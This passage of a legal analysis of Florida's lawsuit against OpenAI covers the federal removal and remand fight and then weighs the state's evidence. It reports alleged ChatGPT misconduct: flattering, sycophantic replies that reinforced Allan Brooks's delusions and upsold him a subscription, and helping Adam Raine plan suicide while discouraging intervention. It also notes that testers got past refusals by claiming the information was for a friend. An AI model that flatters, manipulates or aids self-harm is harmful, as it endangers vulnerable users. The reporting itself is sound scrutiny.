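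The second was her dismissal of the classified documents prosecution on July 15, 2024. Cannon ruled that the appointment of Jack Smith, the special counsel leading the case, was unconstitutional because no statute authorized the attorney general to make it. The Justice Department appealed. After Trump won the 2024 election, it dropped the appeal in his case, citing its policy against prosecuting a sitting president. In early 2025, with Trump back in office, it dropped the appeal for his two co-defendants as well. Her dismissal stands, but the appeals court never decided whether she was right, and other judges do not have to follow her reasoning.

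Cannon has since handled other cases connected to Trump. She presided over the trial of Ryan Routh, whom a jury convicted in September 2025 of trying to assassinate Trump at his golf course in West Palm Beach. In February 2026, she sentenced Routh to life in prison and permanently barred the Justice Department from releasing Smith's report on the documents case.

Some coverage of Florida's lawsuit emphasized Judge Cannon's connection to Trump. A July 8 story from the Spanish news agency EFE ran in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color under the headline *Jueza nombrada por Trump revisará demanda de Florida contra ChatGPT* (2026), or "Trump-appointed judge will review Florida's lawsuit against ChatGPT". Tom's Hardware called her a "Trump ally".

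Such a connection might help Florida, because Uthmeier is a Republican, or OpenAI, because Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Cannon ruled for Florida on the only major question she is known to have decided in the case. The ruling is weak evidence of political preference, because federal judges regularly send cases back to state court when the plaintiff has pleaded only state law. But it counts against the idea that she would favor OpenAI or try to keep a prominent case.

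Cannon's appointment by Trump would not have given either side grounds to remove her. A judge must step aside if someone could reasonably question her impartiality, but courts do not consider who appointed her a sufficient reason. In 2024 Cannon refused to step aside from Routh's case, although Trump was the alleged victim.

### Ten weeks on the federal docket

Florida's July 10 motion to remand set the timetable for most of the case's time in Fort Pierce. Under the court's local rules, the other side normally has 14 days to respond to a motion, and the party that filed it then has seven days to reply, so the deadlines fell on July 24 and July 31. Tom's Hardware reported that the written arguments closed on July 31, so neither side seems to have obtained a significant extension.

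It is unclear whether Cannon held a hearing or paused the other deadlines while she considered the motion. The local rules allow judges to decide motions on written arguments alone. Without a pause or an extension, OpenAI would have had to answer the complaint or ask her to dismiss it soon after removal, possibly as early as July 9. Judges often postpone that step when they may lack jurisdiction, since doing so can spare both sides from arguing about a complaint in the wrong court.

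By August 21, Cannon had had the case for seven weeks, the remand motion for six, and the complete arguments for three. Tom's Hardware wrote that day that she had "had the remand motion for seven weeks", which overstated the time by a week. She ruled by September 10, no more than 41 days after the arguments closed. That is not especially slow for a federal court. Federal law requires public reports on each judge's pending motions only when they have been pending for more than six months.

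The wait still put Florida at a disadvantage, because the Highlands County court could not act on the case until Cannon returned it. If the state had wanted an urgent order against OpenAI in July or August, it would have had to ask Cannon for one while arguing that she had no power over the case. After she sent the case back, Florida took at least 18 days to ask the state court for a temporary injunction.

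## The dispute over federal jurisdiction and the order sending the case back

OpenAI had to convince Judge Cannon that a lawsuit with claims only under Florida law still belonged in federal court. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, has told trial judges to resolve doubts about federal jurisdiction by sending cases back to state court. OpenAI relied on Count IV, a claim under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) based on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). If that count belonged in federal court, the other nine could have been heard there too.

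### Why OpenAI could not rely on diversity

OpenAI could not use diversity jurisdiction because a state is not a citizen of any state, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Postal Telegraph Cable Co. v. Alabama* (1894). The rule also covers agencies that act as an arm of the state. In 1999 the Eleventh Circuit applied it to the University of South Alabama, which had sued several tobacco companies in state court, and ordered the case returned there. Florida's Department of Legal Affairs is at least as closely tied to the state as a public university.

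Florida is also seeking damages for consumers, most of whom are Florida citizens. OpenAI could have argued that those consumers are the real plaintiffs and that their citizenship should count. But most federal appeals courts that have considered this argument look at the lawsuit as a whole, and a state that also seeks penalties and a statewide injunction has its own interest in the case.

Relying on diversity would have caused OpenAI another problem because three of the five corporate defendants are limited liability companies (LLCs). The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy explained in a post about an earlier case that an LLC has the citizenship of each of its members, and of their members if they are LLCs too. In that case, Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued OpenAI in state court for defamation over a false answer from ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the case on diversity grounds but would not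 disclose all its indirect members. Judge Michael Brown sent the case back in October 2023 after OpenAI told him that it was "not in a position to provide further information", according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Defamation Suit Gets Sent Back to Georgia State Court* (2023). OpenAI won the case in state court in 2025.

### The well-pleaded complaint rule

Under the well-pleaded complaint rule, federal-question jurisdiction depends on the plaintiff's own claim, and a defendant cannot create it by raising a federal defense. The standard example is *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1908). Erasmus and Annie Mottley had given up their claims over a train accident in return for free passes for life. When Congress later banned free passes, the railroad stopped renewing theirs, and the couple sued in federal court.

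The Mottleys sued for breach of contract, a state-law claim. The only real disagreement was over the federal ban, but the ban was merely the railroad's expected defense. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, although neither side had raised the issue.

A claim normally arises under the law that gives the plaintiff the right to sue, which for Count IV is FDUTPA. In its July 10 motion, Florida again disclaimed any federal claim, WQCS reported. A plaintiff with both state and federal claims may sue under state law alone, so these disclaimers ruled out the usual kind of federal-question case.

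They did not settle the matter entirely, because a plaintiff cannot avoid federal court just by labeling a claim as a state one when it depends on federal law. OpenAI could therefore still make two narrower arguments, that Count IV raises an important federal issue and that COPPA completely preempts the state claim.

### The federal issue inside Count IV

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for the first argument in *Grable & Sons Metal Products v. Darue Engineering* (2005) and restated it in *Gunn v. Minton* (2013). A state-law claim can come into federal court if it contains a federal issue that is:

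1. necessarily raised,
2. actually disputed,
3. substantial, and
4. suitable for a federal court to decide without upsetting the balance that Congress has struck between federal and state courts.

A claim must meet all four conditions, and few do. The claim in *Grable* met them, but the claim in *Gunn* did not. Neither did the claims in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Thompson* (1986), an older case that closely resembles Florida's.

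| Case | State-law claim | Federal issue inside it | Federal jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Merrell Dow* (1986) | Families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects | Whether the drug's label broke federal labeling law | No, 5–4 |
| *Grable* (2005) | A company claimed to own land that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized and sold | Whether the IRS had notified the company properly | Yes, 9–0 |
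| *Gunn* (2013) | An inventor accused his lawyers of malpractice in a patent case | Whether an argument they raised too late would have saved the patent | No, 9–0 |

OpenAI had a good argument on the first condition. Count IV was a separate count that rested mainly on COPPA violations, and it asked for its own order requiring OpenAI to carry out its duties under COPPA. A judge would have to decide what COPPA requires to decide whether OpenAI violated FDUTPA by breaking COPPA.

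Florida replied that the alleged COPPA violations are only one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims, according to WQCS. The others concern safety warnings, product testing, ChatGPT's reliability and OpenAI's statements about it, and the state could prove all of them without mentioning COPPA. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of reasoning in *Christianson v. Colt Industries* (1988), which held that a claim with alternative theories does not arise under federal patent law unless patent law is essential to each theory.

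How far this helps Florida depends on what counts as a single claim. If everything Florida alleges under FDUTPA is one claim, the state can win it without COPPA. If Count IV is a separate claim, the theories in the other counts don't help Florida, because OpenAI needed only one federal claim for federal jurisdiction. Florida would then have to rely on Count IV's fallback argument that collecting young children's data without safeguards offends established public policy. A judge could accept that argument without finding that OpenAI broke COPPA, although COPPA is the most obvious evidence of the policy.

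The families in *Merrell Dow* also sued on several theories. The federal issue was in one count, which alleged that a labeling violation was evidence of negligence. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, a federal appeals court had ruled that a jury could find the company negligent without finding any labeling violation. Florida's COPPA theory is harder to separate from the rest of its count, because the COPPA violation is the main unfair practice the state alleges in that count.

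OpenAI had little difficulty with the second condition. Tom's Hardware reported that the company contests Florida's use of COPPA and calls the statute's application to AI a novel question. A disagreement over how federal law applies to the facts is a dispute about a federal issue, even if, as Florida could argue, much of the disagreement is about the facts themselves, such as what OpenAI knew about its users' ages. Those factual disagreements matter more to the third condition.

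That condition was a much bigger obstacle. In *Gunn*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a "substantial" issue must matter to the federal system as a whole, not just to the parties. The malpractice suit in *Gunn* required a court to decide what would have happened if the lawyers had raised a patent argument earlier, but the patent would stay invalid whatever the answer. In *Grable*, by contrast, the federal government had a direct interest in the outcome. It needed to know what notice the IRS must give before selling a taxpayer's property, and buyers needed to know that they would get good title. The question was also almost purely legal, and the answer would apply to other sales.

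OpenAI could argue that its question has similar reach. A ruling on when chatbot companies must get parental consent could affect all of them, and courts in different states might give different answers. The FTC writes and enforces the COPPA regulations for the whole country, so the federal government has some interest in a uniform interpretation.

But the Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument about novelty in *Merrell Dow*. The families suing in that case came from Canada and Scotland, and the drug company argued that whether US labeling law applied to sales abroad was a new and important question. The Court held that jurisdiction does not depend on how novel the federal issue is. It added in *Gunn* that federal courts will get the chance to answer important new questions in cases that arise directly under the federal statute. For COPPA, those would be suits by the FTC or by a state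 that chooses to sue under COPPA itself. Neither the FTC nor a federal judge would have to follow a Highlands County ruling on Count IV.

Count IV also depends heavily on facts, above all on OpenAI's actual knowledge of children's ages. The Eleventh Circuit considered a similar mix of law and fact in *Adventure Outdoors v. Bloomberg* (2008). Georgia gun dealers had sued New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, for defamation after he accused them of illegal sales, so the truth of his statements depended on federal gun law. The court found no federal jurisdiction, in part because the dispute was mostly over what had happened in the dealers' stores. Cannon had to follow that decision, which made OpenAI's argument considerably harder to win.

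On the fourth condition, OpenAI could argue that COPPA gives state attorneys general a federal right to sue, which Florida used against Meta in 2023. The drug company in *Merrell Dow* had no similar argument. Congress had not given private people any right to sue over federal drug labeling, and the Court took this as a sign that Congress did not want such cases in federal court. In *Grable*, Justice David Souter called a federal right to sue a "welcome mat". Hearing Florida's COPPA theory in federal court would therefore not have let in a type of dispute that Congress wanted to keep out.

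Congress allowed states to sue this way but did not require it, and FDUTPA gives Florida independent power to act against unfair practices. Every state has a consumer protection statute, and many let plaintiffs rely on a breach of another law. If borrowing a federal standard were enough for federal jurisdiction, companies could move many ordinary consumer cases into federal court. The Supreme Court also said in *Franchise Tax Board v. Construction Laborers Vacation Trust* (1983) that federal courts should be reluctant to take cases a state has brought in its own courts unless a clear rule demands it. This strongly favored Florida, which was suing in its own courts under its own statute.

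OpenAI's argument was therefore plausible on the first two conditions and weak on the last two, but it had some support in earlier case law. In 2020 the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states, accepted federal jurisdiction over state-law claims from pet owners who said that prescription pet food was a sham. Their complaint relied heavily on alleged violations of federal food and drug law.

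OpenAI might have gained little from winning, as the rest of the pet food case shows. The owners deleted the references to federal law from their complaint and asked to go back to state court. In *Royal Canin U.S.A. v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this amendment ended federal jurisdiction over the whole case. If Cannon had accepted OpenAI's argument, Florida could probably have dropped its COPPA theory and returned to Highlands County with the other nine counts. It would have lost its most specific claim about children's data but could have kept the more general allegations about children in Count I.

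### Complete preemption

Cannon also had to consider whether COPPA completely preempted Florida's claim. Complete preemption is a rule about jurisdiction that turns what looks like a state claim into a federal one from the start. It differs from ordinary preemption, which is a defense on the merits in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff should lose because federal law overrides the state rule.

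Technology companies have used ordinary preemption against state laws on children's online safety. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for the industry, argued to the Ninth Circuit that COPPA preempts a California law on the design of online services that children are likely to use. This was one of several alternative reasons it gave for upholding a lower court's ruling in its favor. A judge who accepted a similar argument from OpenAI could dismiss part or all of Count IV. But because the argument is a defense, the well-pleaded complaint rule prevents OpenAI from using it to get into federal court. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Caterpillar v. Williams* (1987) that the rule applies even if both sides agree that preemption is the only real issue in the case.

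The Supreme Court has found complete preemption under only three statutes, which govern contracts between employers and unions, employee benefit plans, and the interest that national banks charge. For example, an employee's state-law suit over health benefits that an employer's plan refused to pay often counts as a federal claim. In *Beneficial National Bank v. Anderson* (2003), the Court said the key question is whether Congress meant the federal right to sue to be exclusive.

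Two parts of COPPA bear on that question. The first, section 6502(d) of Title 15 of the US Code, bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent with" COPPA's treatment of the same activity. Congress would have had little reason to limit the ban to inconsistent liability if it had wanted to eliminate state claims altogether.

The Ninth Circuit read the provision this way in *Jones v. Google* (2023), in which children sued through their parents over data that Google had allegedly collected on YouTube. It held that COPPA does not preempt state-law claims based on conduct that COPPA itself forbids. The FTC had filed a brief supporting that view. *Jones* was about ordinary preemption, which makes it more damaging to OpenAI's position, because if COPPA does not even provide a defense against a matching state claim, it can hardly replace the claim entirely. Cannon did not have to follow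 another circuit's decision, but *Jones* is the leading one on the subject.

The second part, section 6504, covers suits by states and gave OpenAI its strongest support. An attorney general who sues under COPPA must do so in federal court and normally has to notify the FTC first, and the FTC can then join the case. While the FTC has its own COPPA case against a company, states cannot sue that company under COPPA over the same violation. OpenAI could argue that Congress designed this system to keep enforcement consistent across the country, and that a state can avoid these limits by bringing the same allegations under a state statute.

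This is a reasonable policy concern, but it does not show that Congress meant the federal right to be exclusive. Section 6504 says that a state "may" sue in federal court, but it does not require the state to give up its own consumer protection law in return. The section also preserves the powers that attorneys general have under state law to investigate and to demand documents and testimony. Read together with section 6502(d), it fits more naturally with a system in which states can enforce matching state rules than with one in which COPPA is the only option.

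### Cannon's order

Cannon rejected both narrower arguments for federal jurisdiction. According to Mealey's, she concluded that her court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on the violation of a federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply. Her order sent the whole lawsuit back to state court, including the claims against Altman, Dickerson reported.

It is unclear which of *Grable*'s conditions she thought Count IV failed, though failing any one would have been enough. She most likely found no substantial federal issue, given *Merrell Dow* and *Adventure Outdoors*, but she could also have accepted Florida's point about alternative theories. A ruling that the COPPA issue was not substantial would help almost any state that borrows COPPA's standards in a similar suit, while a ruling about alternative theories would mainly help states that plead more than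 one theory.

Other judges do not have to follow the order, because a federal trial judge's rulings do not bind anyone outside the case. But it gives attorneys general a useful example of how a state can rely on COPPA in some detail and stay in its own courts, provided it sues under its own statute and disclaims any federal claim.

### The limits on an appeal

OpenAI has almost no chance of overturning the order. Section 1447(d) of Title 28 bars federal appeals courts from reviewing a remand order "on appeal or otherwise", even if the judge was wrong. The two main exceptions are for cases that a defendant removed because it was acting for a federal officer and for certain civil rights cases. The Supreme Court has read the ban narrowly enough to allow appeals from some remands on unusual grounds, but the ban still covers remands for lack of jurisdiction. In *Powerex v. Reliant Energy Services*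 (2007), the Court held that an appeals court may do little more than check that the judge's jurisdictional reason was plausible.

The rule favors plaintiffs. If Cannon had kept the case, Florida could have challenged her jurisdiction, though normally only after a final judgment. Congress seems to have accepted occasional mistaken remands because the parties could otherwise spend a year or more on appeal before any court looked at the underlying dispute.

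Florida's lawsuit against Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, shows why the federal officer exception can be valuable. The state sued over a Florida law that restricts children's accounts, and Snap pointed to public information campaigns it had run for the federal government. Judge Mark Walker accepted that Snap had acted as a federal officer and ruled that he had jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*. He then blocked the state from enforcing the law against the company. *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court* (Minsky, 2025) reports that Florida asked the Eleventh Circuit to undo that order and argued that the case belonged in state court.

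A defendant that relies on the federal officer statute does not have to satisfy the well-pleaded complaint rule, and it can appeal if the judge sends the case back. OpenAI's reported arguments concerned COPPA. The company sells services to federal agencies, but to use the statute it would have needed to connect Florida's claims to something it did under a federal officer's direction. That seems difficult for claims about advertising ChatGPT to the public or collecting children's data.

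OpenAI could remove the case to federal court again if Florida changed it and the change created a new basis for federal jurisdiction. It would have 30 days from receiving the amended complaint, motion or other document that first revealed that basis. Florida's September 28 motion for a temporary injunction probably did not provide one. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion seeks an order against collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards. That request resembles COPPA's requirements, but so did the one in the original complaint, and Cannon had already found that the resemblance did not create federal jurisdiction. Even if the motion had provided a new basis, the deadline for relying on it would have passed by about the end of October.

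### Florida's request for legal fees

When a federal judge remands a case, section 1447(c) allows her to make the defendant pay the costs and attorney's fees that the removal caused. In *Martin v. Franklin Capital* (2005), the Supreme Court held that, except in unusual circumstances, a judge should award fees only if the defendant had no "objectively reasonable basis" for removal. The Court wanted to discourage removals meant only to cause delay, without deterring defendants from using a right that Congress had given them.

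It is unclear whether Cannon awarded Florida its fees. The state had a reasonable case for them because *Merrell Dow* and *Gunn* both weighed against OpenAI, the complaint disclaimed any federal claim, and the Supreme Court had not extended complete preemption to another statute since 2003.

Even so, OpenAI probably had the better side of this argument, because a legal position can be wrong and still be objectively reasonable. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a state attorney general's claim built on COPPA belongs in federal court. COPPA gives attorneys general a federal right to sue, which made *Merrell Dow* distinguishable, and the Eighth Circuit accepted a similar argument in its 2020 pet food decision.

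The Walters defamation case shows what can happen when a judge refuses attorney fees. Walters requested them after his case went back to the Georgia court, and Judge Brown denied the request without explanation. The Eleventh Circuit vacated the denial and returned the question to Brown, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Sends OpenAI Fee Fight Back To District Court*. Brown later explained that fees were not appropriate because diversity jurisdiction had appeared clear enough, according to Mealey's *Judge: AI Defamation Case Jurisdiction Uncertainty Didn't Warrant Attorney Fees*.

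Cannon would need to give reasons for a decision about fees, and either side can appeal that decision, though neither can appeal the remand. An appeal would not bring the lawsuit back to federal court, and the amount at stake is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Florida could recover only what it spent fighting the removal, mainly on its July motion and its reply.

### What the detour cost

The removal took up as many as 70 of the 119 days between Florida's complaint and its injunction motion. The state court could resume the case only after the federal clerk mailed it a certified copy of the remand order.

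OpenAI seems to have gained little besides time. It did not get a different judge, a transfer to California or a ruling on the merits. But the time has some value to OpenAI because Florida wants to restrain the company, which could continue to offer ChatGPT and develop new models in the meantime. Florida's accusation of stalling is therefore understandable, although a removal that OpenAI sincerely expected to succeed would have caused the same delay.

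The delay could have been longer if Cannon had held a long series of hearings, or had kept the case and left Florida to challenge her jurisdiction years later. In the Walters case, OpenAI's removal and the remand took about three months, and the dispute over fees continued long afterward.

### What OpenAI can still argue in state court

OpenAI kept all its defenses when Cannon sent the case back to state court. A defendant that removes a case can still object to personal jurisdiction, so all five companies and Altman can argue that Florida's courts have no power over them. Under Florida's rules, a defendant waives that objection by leaving it out of its first motion or answer. A defendant can also immediately appeal a Florida judge's ruling on personal jurisdiction, venue or a temporary injunction, so OpenAI now has more chances of an early appeal than it had over the remand.

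OpenAI can also still raise COPPA as an ordinary preemption defense. Cannon's ruling on complete preemption does not decide that defense, because she considered only whether Florida's claim was really a federal one. Under the reasoning in *Jones*, OpenAI would probably struggle to defeat Count IV completely, since Florida is relying on duties that COPPA already imposes. It has a better argument against the order Florida wants, which goes further than COPPA because it has no actual-knowledge limit. OpenAI can argue that a ban without that limit is "inconsistent with" the federal scheme, and a judge could resolve the objection by adding the limit to the order.

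Two other federal defenses could apply more broadly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content supplied by others. Whether it covers text generated by a company's own chatbot is a difficult question, and Florida can argue that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own content. The First Amendment may give some answers more protection, though it does not protect false advertising. Florida's courts can rule on both defenses, as state courts routinely rule on constitutional questions in criminal cases.

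OpenAI also keeps its defenses under Florida law, including the argument that ChatGPT is not a product and FDUTPA's exclusion of injury claims. If it loses in Florida's courts on a federal point, such as preemption or the First Amendment, it can ask the US Supreme Court to review that point. The Court accepts very few such cases, so the Florida courts will probably make the final decision on how COPPA applies to ChatGPT in this lawsuit.

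## What Florida says ChatGPT did, and the evidence it cites

Paragraphs 31 to 171 of the complaint set out Florida's version of the facts. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe even though its answers were unreliable and sometimes dangerous, especially for children. It also alleges that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable and humanlike to keep people using it, and that managers, above all Altman, put release dates ahead of safety testing.

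Florida drew almost all of this from public material: news reports, academic studies, other people's lawsuits and OpenAI's own posts. That is normal for a complaint, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes the allegations are true. At trial, a magazine article would rarely be enough, and Florida would need admissible evidence, such as chat logs and testimony from people with direct knowledge.

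### Safety marketing and unreliable answers

The complaint begins with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which carries the slogan "Built with safety in mind", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. Florida responds, "Not so." The state also cites OpenAI's assurance to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers by default, posts promoting functions for minors, and others presenting the chatbot as a way to manage health care. Florida should have little trouble proving that OpenAI made these statements, since the company published them, but showing that they were misleading is harder.

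Some of Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable comes from courts. Judges have fined lawyers in California, New York and Florida between $1,000 and $10,000 over AI-assisted filings, some of which cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Mark Klingensmith, a former chief judge of a Florida appeals court, said his court was seeing more misuse of AI. These examples show that ChatGPT can invent sources, but not how often it does.

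To show how often chatbots make errors, Florida cites a study "produced by the BBC and NPR", which it says found errors in around 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. The BBC led the study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and NPR was one of 22 participating organizations. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of four AI assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

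The 45% figure is the share of answers with at least one "significant issue", such as a missing or misleading source, a lack of context, or a factual mistake. It is an average across four products, and Google's Gemini raised it.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
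| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the EBU's published counts and leaves out misquotations. By using the average, Florida overstates ChatGPT's overall rate, which was 36%. But ChatGPT had the highest rate of serious factual inaccuracy of the four, at about one answer in five, so a more careful reading of the study would still have helped the state.

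The broadcasters have a stake in the findings because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. But they also reported that the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

Florida also misdescribes a medical study, partly to its own disadvantage. It says that people who use AI "are misdiagnosed by the AI just as often" as people who try to diagnose themselves. The claim comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. They randomly assigned participants to one of three AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally choose at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

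The chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do next, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance.

But some of the failures came from how participants used the models. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the full scenario directly, it named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. In conversations with participants, it named one in only 65.7%, often because people left out important symptoms. Many participants then did not include the right suggestion in their final answer.

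OpenAI could use these results to argue that ChatGPT's medical knowledge was good and that users asked poor questions. That defense would be awkward because OpenAI promotes the product to people without medical training. The study offers stronger support for Florida's claim that health marketing could mislead consumers than for its claim that ChatGPT misdiagnosed them. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and people describing their own symptoms might give more complete information.

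### Harm to children and teenagers

Much of Florida's evidence about how ChatGPT treats children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation of AI companies. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), CCDH researchers created accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT 60 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They then repeated each question 20 times through OpenAI's API, which software developers use to access its models. CCDH rated 53% of these 1,200 answers as harmful, and 47% of the harmful answers suggested a follow-up.

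Florida says that in "a typical conversation with ChatGPT," the chatbot gives a brief warning followed by detailed, dangerous advice. That pattern was typical of CCDH's test conversations, which researchers designed to find failures. The test did not measure how often real teenagers ask such questions or receive such answers. CCDH also decided for itself which answers were harmful.

Florida quotes the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, as saying his first reaction was that ChatGPT had "no guardrails". It had some, but they were weak. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, and *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that ChatGPT often shared helpful information such as a crisis hotline. It also refused some requests, but the researchers could get around a refusal by claiming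 the information was for a friend or a presentation. OpenAI did not directly dispute the findings and said it was still improving how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations.

The AP also noted that much of the information is available through an ordinary search engine. Ahmed answered that ChatGPT combines it into a plan for a particular person and that users see the chatbot as a trusted companion. That difference is real, and it matters to Florida's case because otherwise OpenAI could say that it only made public information easier to find.

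Florida goes too far when it claims that "[e]very investigation into adolescent use of ChatGPT leads to the same result". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that the complaint cites several times, rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers and considered it safer than products built to play realistic characters or romantic partners. The complaint mentions the group's advice that under-18s should not use AI for companionship but leaves out the rating.

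Several other studies that Florida cites are mainly about those riskier products or similar ones:

- Researchers at Drexel University examined teenagers' Reddit posts about overreliance on "AI companion chatbots", according to the paper's title. Florida describes the subject as AI "such as ChatGPT".
- Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, tested how "AI therapy bots" respond to distressed adolescents. Florida says that ChatGPT was among the chatbots he examined but gives only combined results, such as 90% support for a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month.
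- Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, described a chatbot that encouraged a researcher posing as a girl who heard voices to go into the woods. Florida does not name the chatbot.

These studies may show that teenagers can become dependent on chatbots, or that chatbots handle mental illness badly. They are much weaker evidence that ChatGPT in particular has either problem, because companion apps and general assistants can have different instructions, safeguards and users.

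### The deaths and other incidents

The complaint's most detailed account of a child's death concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Florida takes it from the lawsuit his parents filed against OpenAI in California state court that August, which quotes his messages with ChatGPT. According to the Florida Attorney General, ChatGPT wrote that it would not try to talk Raine out of his feelings, helped him plan his death and drafted a suicide note. It also allegedly discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene.

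Florida alleges that ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in these discussions. In its November 2025 answer to the parents' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline and then continue a harmful conversation. Determining how often each happened would require the full chat history rather than quotations selected by either side.

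The state also stretches a quotation to suggest that OpenAI intended this behavior. It says ChatGPT did "exactly what Defendants designed" it to do, and cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's praise for a model that can do more "with less guidance". Brockman was talking about the ability of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a year after Raine died, to work out unclear problems, not about suicide.

The case of Allan Brooks involves delusion rather than death. Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school, began by discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. Over several weeks, it allegedly persuaded him that he had made a historic discovery, broken modern cryptography and attracted government surveillance. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said it was not. ChatGPT also allegedly told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one.

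Florida's source for Brooks is a March 2026 article in the magazine *Toronto Life*. The article draws on an analysis of the chat logs by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found that the chatbot sided with Brooks in 86% of the exchanges and praised him in 91%. The Brooks case is one of the better documented in the complaint because someone other than Brooks has examined the logs, and Brooks can testify about how the replies affected him. However, he has an interest in the outcome because he is suing OpenAI himself.

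The support for the other incidents varies widely.

| Person or event | What Florida alleges about ChatGPT | Source cited in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager | Gave him unsafe drug advice before his death | News report on his parents' lawsuit |
| Joshua Enneking | Insulted him and encouraged his suicide | Lawsuit over his death |
| Zane Shamblin, aged 23 | Affirmed his plan to die by suicide | CNN report |
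| Eugene Torres, an accountant | Reinforced a belief that he lived in a false reality | *New York Times* report |
| Two University of South Florida students | Advised the man accused of killing them | None |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Reinforced his suspicions about his mother, whom he later killed | None |
| Samuel Whittemore | Held long conversations with him before he killed his wife | None |
| Matthew Livelsberger | Helped him plan an explosion in Las Vegas | None |
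| Jesse Van Rootselaar | Held long conversations with the attacker before killings in British Columbia | None |

An allegation without a citation may still be true, and journalists have covered several of these events extensively. But for Whittemore and Van Rootselaar, Florida alleges little more than that they talked to ChatGPT a great deal and then killed people, which does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed to the killings.

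Of these incidents, the complaint places only the Florida State University shooting and the killing of the two University of South Florida students in Florida. The others can help the state show that OpenAI knew about a danger, if the company learned of them early enough, but they are less useful for showing how much harm Floridians suffered.

### Agreeable and humanlike design

Florida attributes many of these incidents to "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. The state says OpenAI designed ChatGPT this way to draw people into longer conversations, which produce training data and subscriptions. Florida makes a similar argument about ChatGPT's use of "I", its imitation of emotion and its suggestions for what to discuss next.

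There is good evidence that ChatGPT has been sycophantic. The *Washington Post* analyzed 47,000 conversations that users had shared publicly and found that ChatGPT told them "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is a rough measure of sycophancy, since many questions deserve a "yes", and publicly shared conversations may not be typical.

The evidence that OpenAI wanted this behavior is weaker. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them, so sycophancy can develop without anyone intending it. A company could still be at fault if it noticed the problem but didn't fix it because sycophancy increased use. Florida would probably need internal messages or test results to prove that.

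The state relies heavily on OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o's answers had "skewed toward" being "overly supportive but disingenuous". It links this admission to people it says used GPT-4o, including Raine and Brooks. But the admission was about an update that OpenAI released on April 25 and began withdrawing three days later. Raine had died two weeks before the update, and Brooks's conversations about his supposed discovery took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. GPT-4o may well have been too agreeable before and after those few days, as Adler's analysis suggests for Brooks, but the admission does not prove it.

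To support its claim that heavy use is harmful, Florida cites *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Four of the 11 researchers worked for OpenAI.

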